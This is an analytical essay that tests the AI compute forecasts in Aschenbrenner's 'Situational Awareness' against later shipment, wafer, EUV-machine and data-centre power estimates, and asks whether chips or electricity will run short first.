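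Aschenbrenner expected companies to ship 5–10 million H100e in 2024, and output was at about the bottom of that range. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 3.4 million for the first nine months. The stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million, so it grew by about 13 million from about 6.7 million. Epoch AI puts this growth at 2.7 times the previous year's, which makes 2024 about 4.9 million. Subtracting the 1.6 million from 2022 and 2023 from the 6.7 million gives 5.1 million for 2024.

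Nvidia accounts for much of the shortfall. Situational Awareness projected that it would ship about 5 million data-centre processors in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that it shipped 3.8 million. About a quarter of those, 960,000, were H20s, a slower model that Nvidia designed for China. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, so together they added only 144,000 H100e.

The industry caught up with Aschenbrenner's table in 2025. His figures for 2024 and 2026 imply about 13 million H100e for that year, which matches Epoch AI's data. There is no full-year count for 2026 yet, but two growth rates from Epoch AI imply similar totals. Epoch AI finds that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would take 13 million to about 33 million. *AI chips*, a collection of Epoch AI's recent findings, reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. At that rate the stock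 would grow from 20 million to 52 million, adding 32 million. Both estimates are about 30% above the 24–26 million in Aschenbrenner's table.

Google's chips are part of the reason. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. These were equivalent to 2 million H100e, twice the previous quarter's total and about 40% of what all companies combined sold in 2024.

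Aschenbrenner's assumption that shipments would double each year has so far been too low. He based it on spending doubling each year and the price of computing hardly falling. Epoch AI instead expects the largest cloud companies to raise their capital spending by about 70% a year and chips to become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which gives growth of 2.2 times a year. The market research firm IDC put spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at $318 billion, compared with about $270 billion implied by Aschenbrenner's table, assuming steady growth from 2024 to 2026.

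Growth may be slowing. Epoch AI notes that new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but that slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026. Once Rubins make up much of the total, the result will also depend on the number format, since each counts as 8.8 H100e in 8-bit and 4 in 16-bit.

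Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in The New York Times that Epoch AI expects the present total of about 20 million H100e to double roughly every nine months, reaching about 200 million by the end of 2028. A tenfold increase at that pace takes 30 months, so the present total must be the stock in mid-2026. Companies had already sold 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The two dates are consistent if the projection counts chips in service and installation takes about six months.

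Aschenbrenner's industry table implies a stock of 192 million H100e at the end of 2028, almost the same as the projection. If the stock doubles every nine months, it would be 79 million a year earlier, so companies would put about 120 million into service during 2028. If the 2.5-fold growth in sales continues, about 210 million would be sold that year. His 100 million looks a little low on either basis. In 16-bit terms it may be too high, because 120 million H100e supplied entirely by Rubins would be 14 million chips with the 16-bit speed of only 55 million H100s.

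| Year | Shipments in the industry table | Estimated shipments | Largest site at year's end | Site's share of the year's shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5–10 million | ~5 million | 0.1 million | 2% |
| 2025 | ~13 million | ~13 million | 0.47 million | 3.5% |
| 2026 | 24–26 million | ~33 million | 1.5 million | 4.5% |
| 2028 | ~100 million | 120–210 million | ~5 million | 2–4% |

Up to 2026, the largest site's share of a year's world chip output rose from 2% to 4.5%, much as Aschenbrenner's tables imply. The sites now planned for 2028 would end that rise. The last row uses the 5 million H100e that Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to hold when complete. On Epoch AI's list of planned sites, the record also grows more slowly than chip sales, rising 2.2 times a year from 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. Companies could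 still announce larger sites or enlarge these, so the list may understate what they will have running at the end of 2028.

### The number and cost of the fabs

Aschenbrenner's own wafer figures imply fewer new Gigafabs than the "dozens" he expected. TSMC would need 11.4 million wafers to make 400 million H100s a year. That is the output of nine or ten Gigafabs, even if TSMC used none of its existing lines. Making 500 million a year would take twelve.

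The Gigafab price is too low by a larger factor. The $20 billion in *Situational Awareness* works out to $200,000 for each wafer the plant can start in a month. The plant size and price in Tom's Hardware work out to $1.25–1.75 million, six to nine times as much. The two plants may not be alike, since the newer price is for one that can make 2 nm chips, and an H100 needs only 5 nm.

The table below shows how far the errors cancel for 400 million H100s a year. It takes "dozens" to mean between 24 and 48.

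| Basis | Number of plants | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's count and price | 24–48 | $20 billion | $480–960 billion |
| His plant size and price, recalculated | 9.5 | $20 billion | $190 billion |
| Plants of 20,000 wafers a month | 48 | $25–35 billion | $1.2–1.7 trillion |
| The same, less TSMC's capacity in 2024 | 35 | $25–35 billion | $0.9–1.2 trillion |

Situational Awareness overstates the number of Gigafabs by a factor of 2.5 to 5 and understates the cost of capacity by a factor of 6 to 9. The first error offsets much of the second, so the implied bill for logic plants is too low by a factor of 1.2 to 3.5 if TSMC has to build all the capacity. If TSMC can also use its existing lines, the bill could be about right. Correcting only the number of plants would give $190 billion, which is much further from the likely cost than the original figure.

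His total of more than $1 trillion also covers memory, packaging and networking. The memory for 400 million H100s comes to 32 exabytes. At the 1,190 GB a wafer used above, that would take about 27 million DRAM wafers a year, the output of 15 plants making 150,000 wafers a month each. At $20 billion each, the plants would add $300 billion, bringing the cost to between $1.2 and $2 trillion before packaging. That is consistent with his total, and would be 15–25% of the $8 trillion he expects the world to invest in AI in 2030 alone. The plants would keep producing for years afterwards.

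Building the plants fast enough could be harder than paying for them. TSMC runs about 50 plants for 300 mm wafers, according to Tom's Hardware, and took two decades to build them. The 48 plants in the table would have to be built in about six years.

Aschenbrenner estimated from TSMC's revenue that the company had roughly doubled in the previous five years, and that it would have to grow at least twice as fast. His figures support this. If AI chips need four times TSMC's 2024 capacity in 2030 and other customers still need as much as they used in 2024, the company has to grow about fivefold in six years, or double every 2.6 years. World output of 3 and 5 nm wafers doubled between 2024 and 2026 on the estimates above, but much of that came from 3 nm lines that TSMC was already bringing up to full speed, which takes less time than building new plants.

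Better chips could make many of the plants unnecessary. If Rubins supplied the 400 million H100e, their compute dies alone would take 5.6 million wafers measured by 16-bit performance, or 2.6 million by 8-bit performance, compared with an estimated 5.1 million 3 and 5 nm wafers made in 2026. Most of that saving disappears with Dylan Patel's higher wafer count, which implies 37 H100e per wafer by 8-bit performance. At that rate, 400 million H100e would take 10.8 million wafers, close to the 11.4 million given by Aschenbrenner's ratio.

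### An audit from June 2025

A year after the essays came out, a reader posted an audit of their forecasts online. The reader concluded that investment, electricity use and chip production were growing as Aschenbrenner had forecast, but that the largest training job was about half an order of magnitude behind. Later data support most of these conclusions, though some of the audit's calculations are flawed.

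The weakest figure is the share of TSMC's wafers that went into AI chips, which the auditor put at 6–7% for 2025. The auditor divided Morgan Stanley's estimate of 688,000 wafers for AI processors by 70–80% of the 14–15 million wafers that TSMC expected to ship, taking that to be the part made on 7 nm and newer processes. TSMC could not have made 10–12 million such wafers. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped about 3.4 million at 3 and 5 nm in 2025, and its 7 nm lines would add at most 1.8 million. The 70–80% looks like a share of revenue, since 5, 3 and 2 nm wafers alone brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

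The numerator is doubtful too, because Morgan Stanley may have counted packaging wafers. Its figure of 688,000 is close to the roughly 640,000 CoWoS wafers that TSMC could package in 2025. Its 2024 figure of about 330,000 is close to that year's packaging capacity of roughly 310,000 and far above the 180,000 logic wafers that Epoch AI estimates the four main American designers used. The bank described the wafers only as being for AI processors, so this is an inference.

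A packaging wafer of Blackwells carries about 27 good compute dies, which take three-quarters of a logic wafer to make, so 688,000 packaging wafers need about 520,000 logic wafers. Epoch AI's shipment figures imply fewer, because 13 million H100e at 35 to 44 per wafer would need 300,000 to 380,000. The full range of 300,000 to 520,000 is 10–17% of the 3 million wafers behind Aschenbrenner's wafer column. His path from 5–10% in 2024 to 25% in 2026 passes through about 14% in 2025. The auditor set a 2025 target in the mid-teens but counted the forecast as met at 6–7%. The 10–17% share, which uses a suitable denominator, fits that target much better.

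The accelerator count has a similar problem with units. The auditor estimated 12–16 million accelerators for 2025 and compared them with a target of 15–20 million H100e. If half of 12 million accelerators had been Blackwells, at 2.5 H100s each, the total would have been 21 million H100e. Epoch AI's later estimate of 13 million H100e happens to fall within the auditor's range, but it measures computing speed, while the auditor counted chips. For electricity, the auditor added 7–9 GW of power contracted for 2025 to 2027 to existing demand and compared the sum with the forecast for 2025, which made the industry look further along than it was.

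The auditor judged the largest cluster more strictly than later evidence requires. Aschenbrenner's path implies about 300,000 H100e for the middle of 2025, while the largest acknowledged training jobs used 100,000 to 150,000. Epoch AI has since estimated that New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, reached 300,000 H100e on 23 June 2025. However, neither company has said how many of the site's chips worked on one model at the same time.

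## Whether power runs short before chips

An accelerator is useful only where there is electricity to run it, and Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the scarcer of the two. In Situational Awareness he calls power "probably the single biggest constraint" on the supply side and chips a smaller one. He gives four reasons:

1. AI chips took less than a tenth of TSMC's leading-edge wafers in 2024.
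2. That share can grow, because TSMC can give AI companies wafers that now go to other buyers.
3. Packaging and HBM would hold up production in the near term, but manufacturers can expand both fairly easily.
4. Power, land, permits and construction take much longer to arrange than the year or so that a buyer might wait for accelerators.

If all four hold, a company planning a large cluster will have its chips before it has the power to run them. Aschenbrenner thought this was already true for the clusters of 2026 and 2028. He expected chips to become harder to get, since AI would need several times TSMC's 2024 capacity by 2030.

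### Idle phones and busy data centres

Made of H100s, the 2030 cluster would take about a year of TSMC's existing 3 and 5 nm output, so the factories to make its chips already exist. But the cluster would draw 100 GW, a fifth of US electricity, and most of the power plants needed to supply it do not exist. The difference arises because most chips are idle most of the time, an explanation Aschenbrenner credits in a footnote to Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI. Smartphones took close to half of leading-edge chips in 2024, but phones are idle for much of the day, and their designers choose circuits that save battery power. A data centre runs its accelerators near full power around the clock. When TSMC makes accelerators instead of phone chips, it processes the same number of wafers, but electricity demand rises steeply.

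Switching one wafer from phone chips to H100s raises the electricity use of the resulting devices roughly a hundredfold. A wafer yields 35 H100s, which draw 35 kW at Aschenbrenner's figure of one kilowatt each. If a phone chip measures 100 mm², about 640 fit on a wafer, and perhaps 500 of them work. A phone that drains a 15 watt-hour battery every day draws about 0.6 watts on average, so 500 phones draw about 310 watts, including their screens.

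TSMC can shift wafers to AI chips only while other customers are still using some of its leading-edge capacity. Once AI chips fill the leading-edge lines, making more accelerators requires more factories, and Shulman's reason for expecting power to run short first no longer applies.

### AI's share of the wafers

Aschenbrenner's first premise was right for 2024 and nearly right for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's 3 and 5 nm wafers, but more than 90% of its CoWoS packaging and more than 90% of its HBM, measured by value. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

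The calculation matches each chip with the supply available when its parts were made. TSMC finishes a logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before, so the relevant supply for 2025 begins in 2024. That supply was 3.2–3.5 million logic wafers, 580,000–625,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM. Epoch AI converts estimated chip sales into wafers and memory using die sizes and yields, and adds stock held by Nvidia and AMD. It leaves out stock at Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use a little. Companies don't publish unit sales or yields, but errors in estimating them could hardly account for the gap between 12% and 90%.

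*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD have all moved their main accelerators to 3 nm at about the same time, and the accompanying processors and network chips are moving too.

The 60% isn't directly comparable with the 12%, because it covers only the newest process in wide use for AI and includes those supporting chips. Aschenbrenner's own measure gives a fairer comparison. On the estimate above, TSMC will ship roughly 2.1 million 3 nm wafers in 2026, and 60% of that is about 1.2 million. That is 40% of the 3 million wafers a year he took as TSMC's leading-edge capacity, not counting Blackwell's 5 nm wafers. His table has about 25% for 2026, so AI has used up the spare logic capacity faster than he expected.

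### Taking wafers from other buyers

His second premise, that AI could take a larger share, has proved correct. By early 2026, Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. But willingness to pay was not enough to get wafers. Nvidia placed large, non-cancellable orders early. Google asked for more wafers after its AI revenue took off in late 2025, and TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. According to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026), TSMC's 3 nm lines are fully booked through 2026–2027, and some large customers are considering Samsung and Intel instead.

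Chiam and colleagues put smartphones' use of 3 nm wafers at 437,000 in 2026, fewer than the 600,000 inferred above from Patel's ratio. A quarter of those 437,000 wafers would make the 700,000 Rubins mentioned above, so all of them would make 2.8 million. Aschenbrenner's 2028 cluster is equivalent to 10 million H100s, or 2.5 million Rubins in 16-bit arithmetic. On these figures, building it with Rubins would use nearly as much 3 nm capacity as the world's smartphones use in a year.

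Memory makers can also divert supply from consumers, though at a worse conversion rate. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free about 3.5 exabytes of DRAM, but their base case is a fall of only 10–15%. Because HBM takes three or four times the wafer area per bit, the 3.5 exabytes would become only about one exabyte of HBM. The 2028 cluster needs between 0.3 and 1.3 exabytes of HBM, depending on the chip.

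Some of the shortage would disappear if TSMC could make 3 nm chips on its 5 and 7 nm lines. But each process has thousands of steps, and a factory is equipped for its own sequence. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of which need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print the finest patterns. An older line lacks the right number of EUV machines and the right equipment for adding and removing material. TSMC can convert a line by replacing that equipment, but it loses the line's output of older chips in the meantime, and Nvidia still makes Blackwell on a 5 nm process. For now, TSMC is getting more output from its 3 nm factories by sending individual steps to other buildings. Chiam and colleagues expect those factories to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC has no free cleanroom space for more machines.

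The other possibility is to design new accelerators for the old lines. In their March 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as the 7 nm A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and that some of the gain came from better design. He suggested that TSMC's 7 nm wafers might supply another 50 or 100 GW of chips. Dylan Patel thought the industry might eventually try this if demand became extreme, but he expected the chips to be worse than the comparison implies. Large models run on many chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. A 7 nm chip holds fewer circuits, so data has to cross those slow connections more often.

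Patel's main example doesn't fully support his argument. On two large language models at 100 tokens a second, Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as the H100's generation, although its peak speed is only two or three times as high. TSMC makes both on the same family of processes, so the difference came from better design and networking. Designers could presumably bring some of those improvements to 7 nm, as Patel accepts.

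### The machines that print the chips

Patel's case against Aschenbrenner's ranking starts from building times. A chip factory takes two or three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one, and Amazon has finished one in eight months. Packaging and power were the limits in earlier years, but suppliers of both could expand quickly once they saw the demand. Chip makers could also shift leading-edge capacity to AI when phones and computers still used most of it. Patel thinks they have little left to shift, and that a shortage of factory space will last until about 2028. After that he expects the limit to be the number of EUV machines.

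Only one company sells these machines, ASML in the Netherlands. The calculation for a gigawatt of Rubins goes as follows:

- The 3 nm wafers need 20 EUV exposures each. Patel counts 55,000 of these wafers per gigawatt, which makes 1.1 million exposures.
- The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. That works out to roughly five exposures for each of them.
- A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 exposures a year.
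- Two million exposures therefore occupy 3.4 machines for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

ASML makes about 70 machines a year and expects to make 80 in 2027. Patel thinks it will reach only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even if it expands aggressively. Chip makers already have 250 to 300, so they would have about 700 by the end of the decade. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could produce 200 GW of chips a year.

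ASML's output is limited by how hard its machines are to build, not by money. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion and make the chips for a data centre that costs about $50 billion. The Dwarkesh Podcast similarly calculated in 2025 that one year of Nvidia's earnings could pay for three years of TSMC's capital spending. Each machine's light source fires a laser three times at each falling droplet of tin, and the resulting light reflects off about 18 nearly perfect mirrors. Two stages accelerate in opposite directions at about 9 g and have to line up to within about a nanometre. ASML builds each machine, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it over several months. Its supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies, most of which have no plans for the demand that AI companies expect.

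At Patel's ratio, making 10 GW of chips would occupy 35 machines for a year, or 12% of the roughly 300 in use. Making 100 GW would occupy 350, or 117%. If, as above, only the 78% of Aschenbrenner's gigawatts that goes to servers counts, the figures fall to 27 and 273 machines.

The result also depends on the wafer counts, which vary widely between sources. The table shows the same calculation with Bernstein's count and with the one worked out from the contents of a Rubin rack, assuming 20 exposures per logic wafer and five per memory wafer.

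| Source of the wafer count | Machines per GW of servers | 10 GW cluster | 100 GW cluster | 100 GW cluster as share of 300 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 3.5 | 27 | 273 | 91% |
| Bernstein, high case | 2.5 | 19 | 191 | 64% |
| Rebuilt from one rack | 1.5 | 11 | 113 | 38% |

The bottom two rows are too low because they leave out network chips, and the last one also omits the processors' ordinary memory. Even so, in all three rows the 2028 cluster would need less than a tenth of the machines in use, and the 2030 cluster a third or more. The trillion-dollar budget would run out sooner, since at Bernstein's prices it buys 21 GW of Rubins, which would occupy about 58 machines by Patel's ratio.

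How soon the whole industry runs short of machines depends on how fast AI grows. Patel estimates that 20–30 GW of server capacity will be added in 2026, which would occupy 70 to 105 machines. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year while efficiency improves by 26%, the power needed by each year's new chips will double annually. Starting from 25 GW in 2026, the additions would reach 200 GW in 2029. Chip makers would then have about 600 machines, only enough for 170 GW even if they stopped making phone chips.

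For simplicity, Patel leaves out a large factor that would push the date back, which is that ASML keeps making its machines faster. It plans to double the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Memory makers also hope to build DRAM in vertical layers, which would yield many more gigabytes per exposure, but probably not before the end of the decade.

A ceiling of 200 GW is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it would allow about 65 million Rubins a year. That equals 580 million H100e by 8-bit speed or 260 million by 16-bit speed, while the industry table implies shipments of 400–500 million H100e in 2030. With cooling, the 65 million Rubins would draw about 256 GW, more than half of what the United States generates on average. Reaching the chip limit that Patel describes would therefore require the country to expand its electricity supply on a scale it has never attempted.

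### Electricity as a solvable problem

Patel and Aschenbrenner agree on more than their rankings suggest. Aschenbrenner thought that natural gas could power even the 100 GW cluster, and that the barriers to building it were "entirely self-made", meaning permits, regulation and climate commitments. He calculated that 40 rigs could drill the necessary 1,200 wells in ten months. His own figures for how much gas power plants burn imply 1,440 wells with efficient plants and 2,400 with simpler generators, which would take the same rigs 12 to 20 months. That would still be quick, and he expected the turbines to be harder to get than the wells.

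Three companies make the large turbines for the most efficient gas plants, and Elon Musk has found that some turbine blades would not be delivered until after 2030. Patel says buyers can use less efficient equipment instead. He counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, with orders for hundreds of gigawatts. Some convert aircraft engines, and others sell ship engines or fuel cells. He expects on-site generators, which need no grid connection, to supply about half of the data-centre capacity added late in the decade.

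He also sees room on the existing grid, whose operators size it for a few very hot days. If batteries and rarely used plants covered those peaks, he thinks data centres could use about 20% of the roughly one-terawatt grid, or 200 GW. The Dwarkesh Podcast cites a more cautious estimate from Duke University researchers, who found room for 76 GW if data centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year. Patel concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

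Power costs much less than the chips it runs. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt in 2026, 50% more than Aschenbrenner assumed, and Patel thinks even $3,500 would be worth paying. At those prices, 100 GW of gas plants would cost $150–350 billion, or 3–7% of what 100 GW of Rubin would cost at Bernstein's prices. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the hourly cost of running an H100 from about $1.40 to $1.50.

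Workers may be harder to find than fuel. The 1.2 GW site at Abilene employed about 5,000 people during construction, and at that rate building 100 GW would take more than 400,000 workers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects builders to save labour by having factories in Asia assemble whole sections of a data centre.

### The evidence that power still binds

Most of the news from the second half of 2026 supports Aschenbrenner. The most direct evidence is a set of internal Amazon emails that Business Insider obtained and Singh (2026) describes in *What are dark GPUs*. Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion more each month after that, and it was storing some of them in warehouses until the sites had power.

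The reported emails don't show how many racks were waiting, but rack prices give an estimate of the power Amazon had to find. A rack of 72 Blackwells costs about $8 million if Bernstein's comparison with Rubin is right, while the Dwarkesh Podcast used $3.9 million in 2025 for an earlier version. At those prices and 2.94 kW per chip, the August delivery needed 130–270 MW, and each later month's delivery needed 80–160 MW. Connecting that much new load every month is difficult even for a company of Amazon's size, and Amazon also needs power for the other chips it buys.

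Local decisions have delayed other projects. The Week reported in October that Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, a legal warning of delays beyond its control, for its Project Jupiter site in New Mexico. State regulators had blocked the site's gas pipeline. Google halted work on two sites in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. Goldman Sachs estimated that only half of planned data-centre capacity might be completed in the near term. The Oracle and Google cases resemble the self-made barriers that Aschenbrenner described. They also weaken Patel's reply, because a company that generates its own electricity still needs a pipeline and a permit.

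Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity but has difficulty delivering it where data centres need it. The International Energy Agency describes the same obstacle. According to its 2026 outlook, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, renewable power plants take one to five years to build and transmission lines take three to five times as long.

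The IEA expects data centres of all kinds to add 120 GW worldwide by the end of the decade, doubling today's capacity, with 75% of the addition for AI. That 90 GW for AI is less than the single cluster in Aschenbrenner's 2030 row would use. Spread over four years, it is about 22 GW a year, no more than Patel says the industry is adding in 2026. Making the chips to use that power would occupy only about 60 EUV machines a year, so the shortage Patel predicts would not occur.

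Chip sales are already on course to require more power than that forecast allows. If companies ship 120 million H100e in 2028, the low end of the estimate above, the chips will need about 58 GW at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for that year. One year of shipments would then use almost two-thirds of the power that the IEA expects AI to gain by 2030. Either the IEA has underestimated how fast companies can add power, or many of those chips will sit unused until power is available, or customers won't order them.

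Another forecast deserves less weight. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that the hardware shortage is expected to ease by late 2027 or early 2028, but the research firm Gartner warns that growing power demand could halt new construction by 2030. The tenfold gap in the headline comes from the insurance broker Howden, which compared annual growth since 2000 of 19% for data-centre demand and 2% for the grid. Data-centre demand can grow ten times as fast as the grid for many years while it is still a small part of the total, and TechRadar puts its share at about 5% in 2025. Some companies are also avoiding the grid. The article reports that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on its own gas turbines, which would buy 1.0–2.3 GW at $1,500–3,500 per kilowatt.

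Patel's argument is strongest for the world's total output of accelerators, because every AI company draws on the same factories. The owner of a single cluster can outbid other buyers for chips, but needs the electricity in one place unless it can train across many sites. The 2028 cluster would need less than a tenth of the EUV machines in use, yet only a few planned sites approach 10 GW. Aschenbrenner's ranking still looks right for that cluster, but it has become doubtful for the industry as a whole, because 3 nm wafers, memory and powered sites are all short at once.

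### A forecast from 2024

Two months after Aschenbrenner published, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, examining power, chips, data and the delays in sending signals between machines. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, was probably feasible by 2030. Like Aschenbrenner, it expected power to become the limiting factor first, followed by chip production.

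The study estimated that such a run would need only about 6 GW and 20 million H100e, far less than Aschenbrenner's row for 2030, although both describe a 10,000-fold increase in compute over GPT-4. The estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100s with an installed power of 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. However, its chips would be four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and the run would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's.

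The study estimated that the power supply in 2030 could support a single campus of 1–5 GW, or 2–45 GW across several sites, with a central estimate of about 8 GW. It also estimated that one developer could have 100 million H100e for training, within a range of 20 to 400 million. At 0.3 kW each, 100 million would need 30 GW. The central estimate for power would cover only about a quarter of that, so power was the tighter limit.

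Several of the inputs have since changed:

| | Epoch AI's 2024 study | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of CoWoS capacity | 30–100% a year | about 120% a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| Share of leading-edge wafers | around 20% for data-centre GPUs up to 2030 | just under 60% of 3 nm wafers for all AI chips in 2026 |
| AI data centres in North America | 3 GW at the end of 2023, about 30 GW in 2030 | about 20 GW added in the US in 2026 alone, according to Patel |
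| Largest campus | 1–5 GW by 2030 | 1.2 GW of IT power running, and 4.25 GW leased in Ohio |

The study deliberately based its power estimates on forecasts from utilities and analysts, and companies have since added power much faster than those forecasts. It also judged that wafers were unlikely to be the main limit because data-centre GPUs used so few of them, but they now use more. Both changes narrow the gap between the power and chip limits, and on Patel's figures chips run short before power.

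### What would decide the question

What owners do with old accelerators may be the clearest test of whether power or chips are scarcer. On the same power, Rubins do about 2.5 to 3.7 times as much 8-bit work as H100s. An owner who can buy Rubins but cannot get more electricity should therefore scrap working H100s to make room, while one who cannot get enough new chips should keep the old ones running. By March 2026, Patel had seen AI laboratories sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, well above the $1.40 they cost to run. That suggests chips were scarcer, but Rubin was not yet on sale. The test will mean more in 2027, when Rubins should be available in large numbers. If H100 rents fall sharply while demand for AI keeps growing, power is probably the tighter limit.

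The delay between a chip's sale and its first use, which Epoch AI put at three to six months for 2025, is another sign of whether power or chips are short. If sites lack power, the delay should lengthen and chips should pile up in warehouses, whereas a chip shortage should leave halls with power and cooling standing empty. Patel reported delays to data centres in March and Amazon was storing racks by the autumn, so the sites seem to have been late in both cases. However, few companies publish figures on stored chips or empty halls, and a company paying for idle chips has good reason not to disclose them.

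TSMC's orders would also indicate whether power is running short. AI companies that cannot power their chips will eventually postpone orders, leaving spare capacity on the 3 nm lines. If those lines stay full in 2027, with AI's share near the 86% that Chiam and colleagues forecast, it would mean that buyers were still finding places to run their chips. ASML's deliveries matter mainly after 2027, because TSMC will lack room for many more lithography machines until its new factories open. If ASML were delivering well over 100 machines a year by 2030, or if each machine exposed many more wafers than today's 75 an hour, the shortage Patel expects would come later or not at all.
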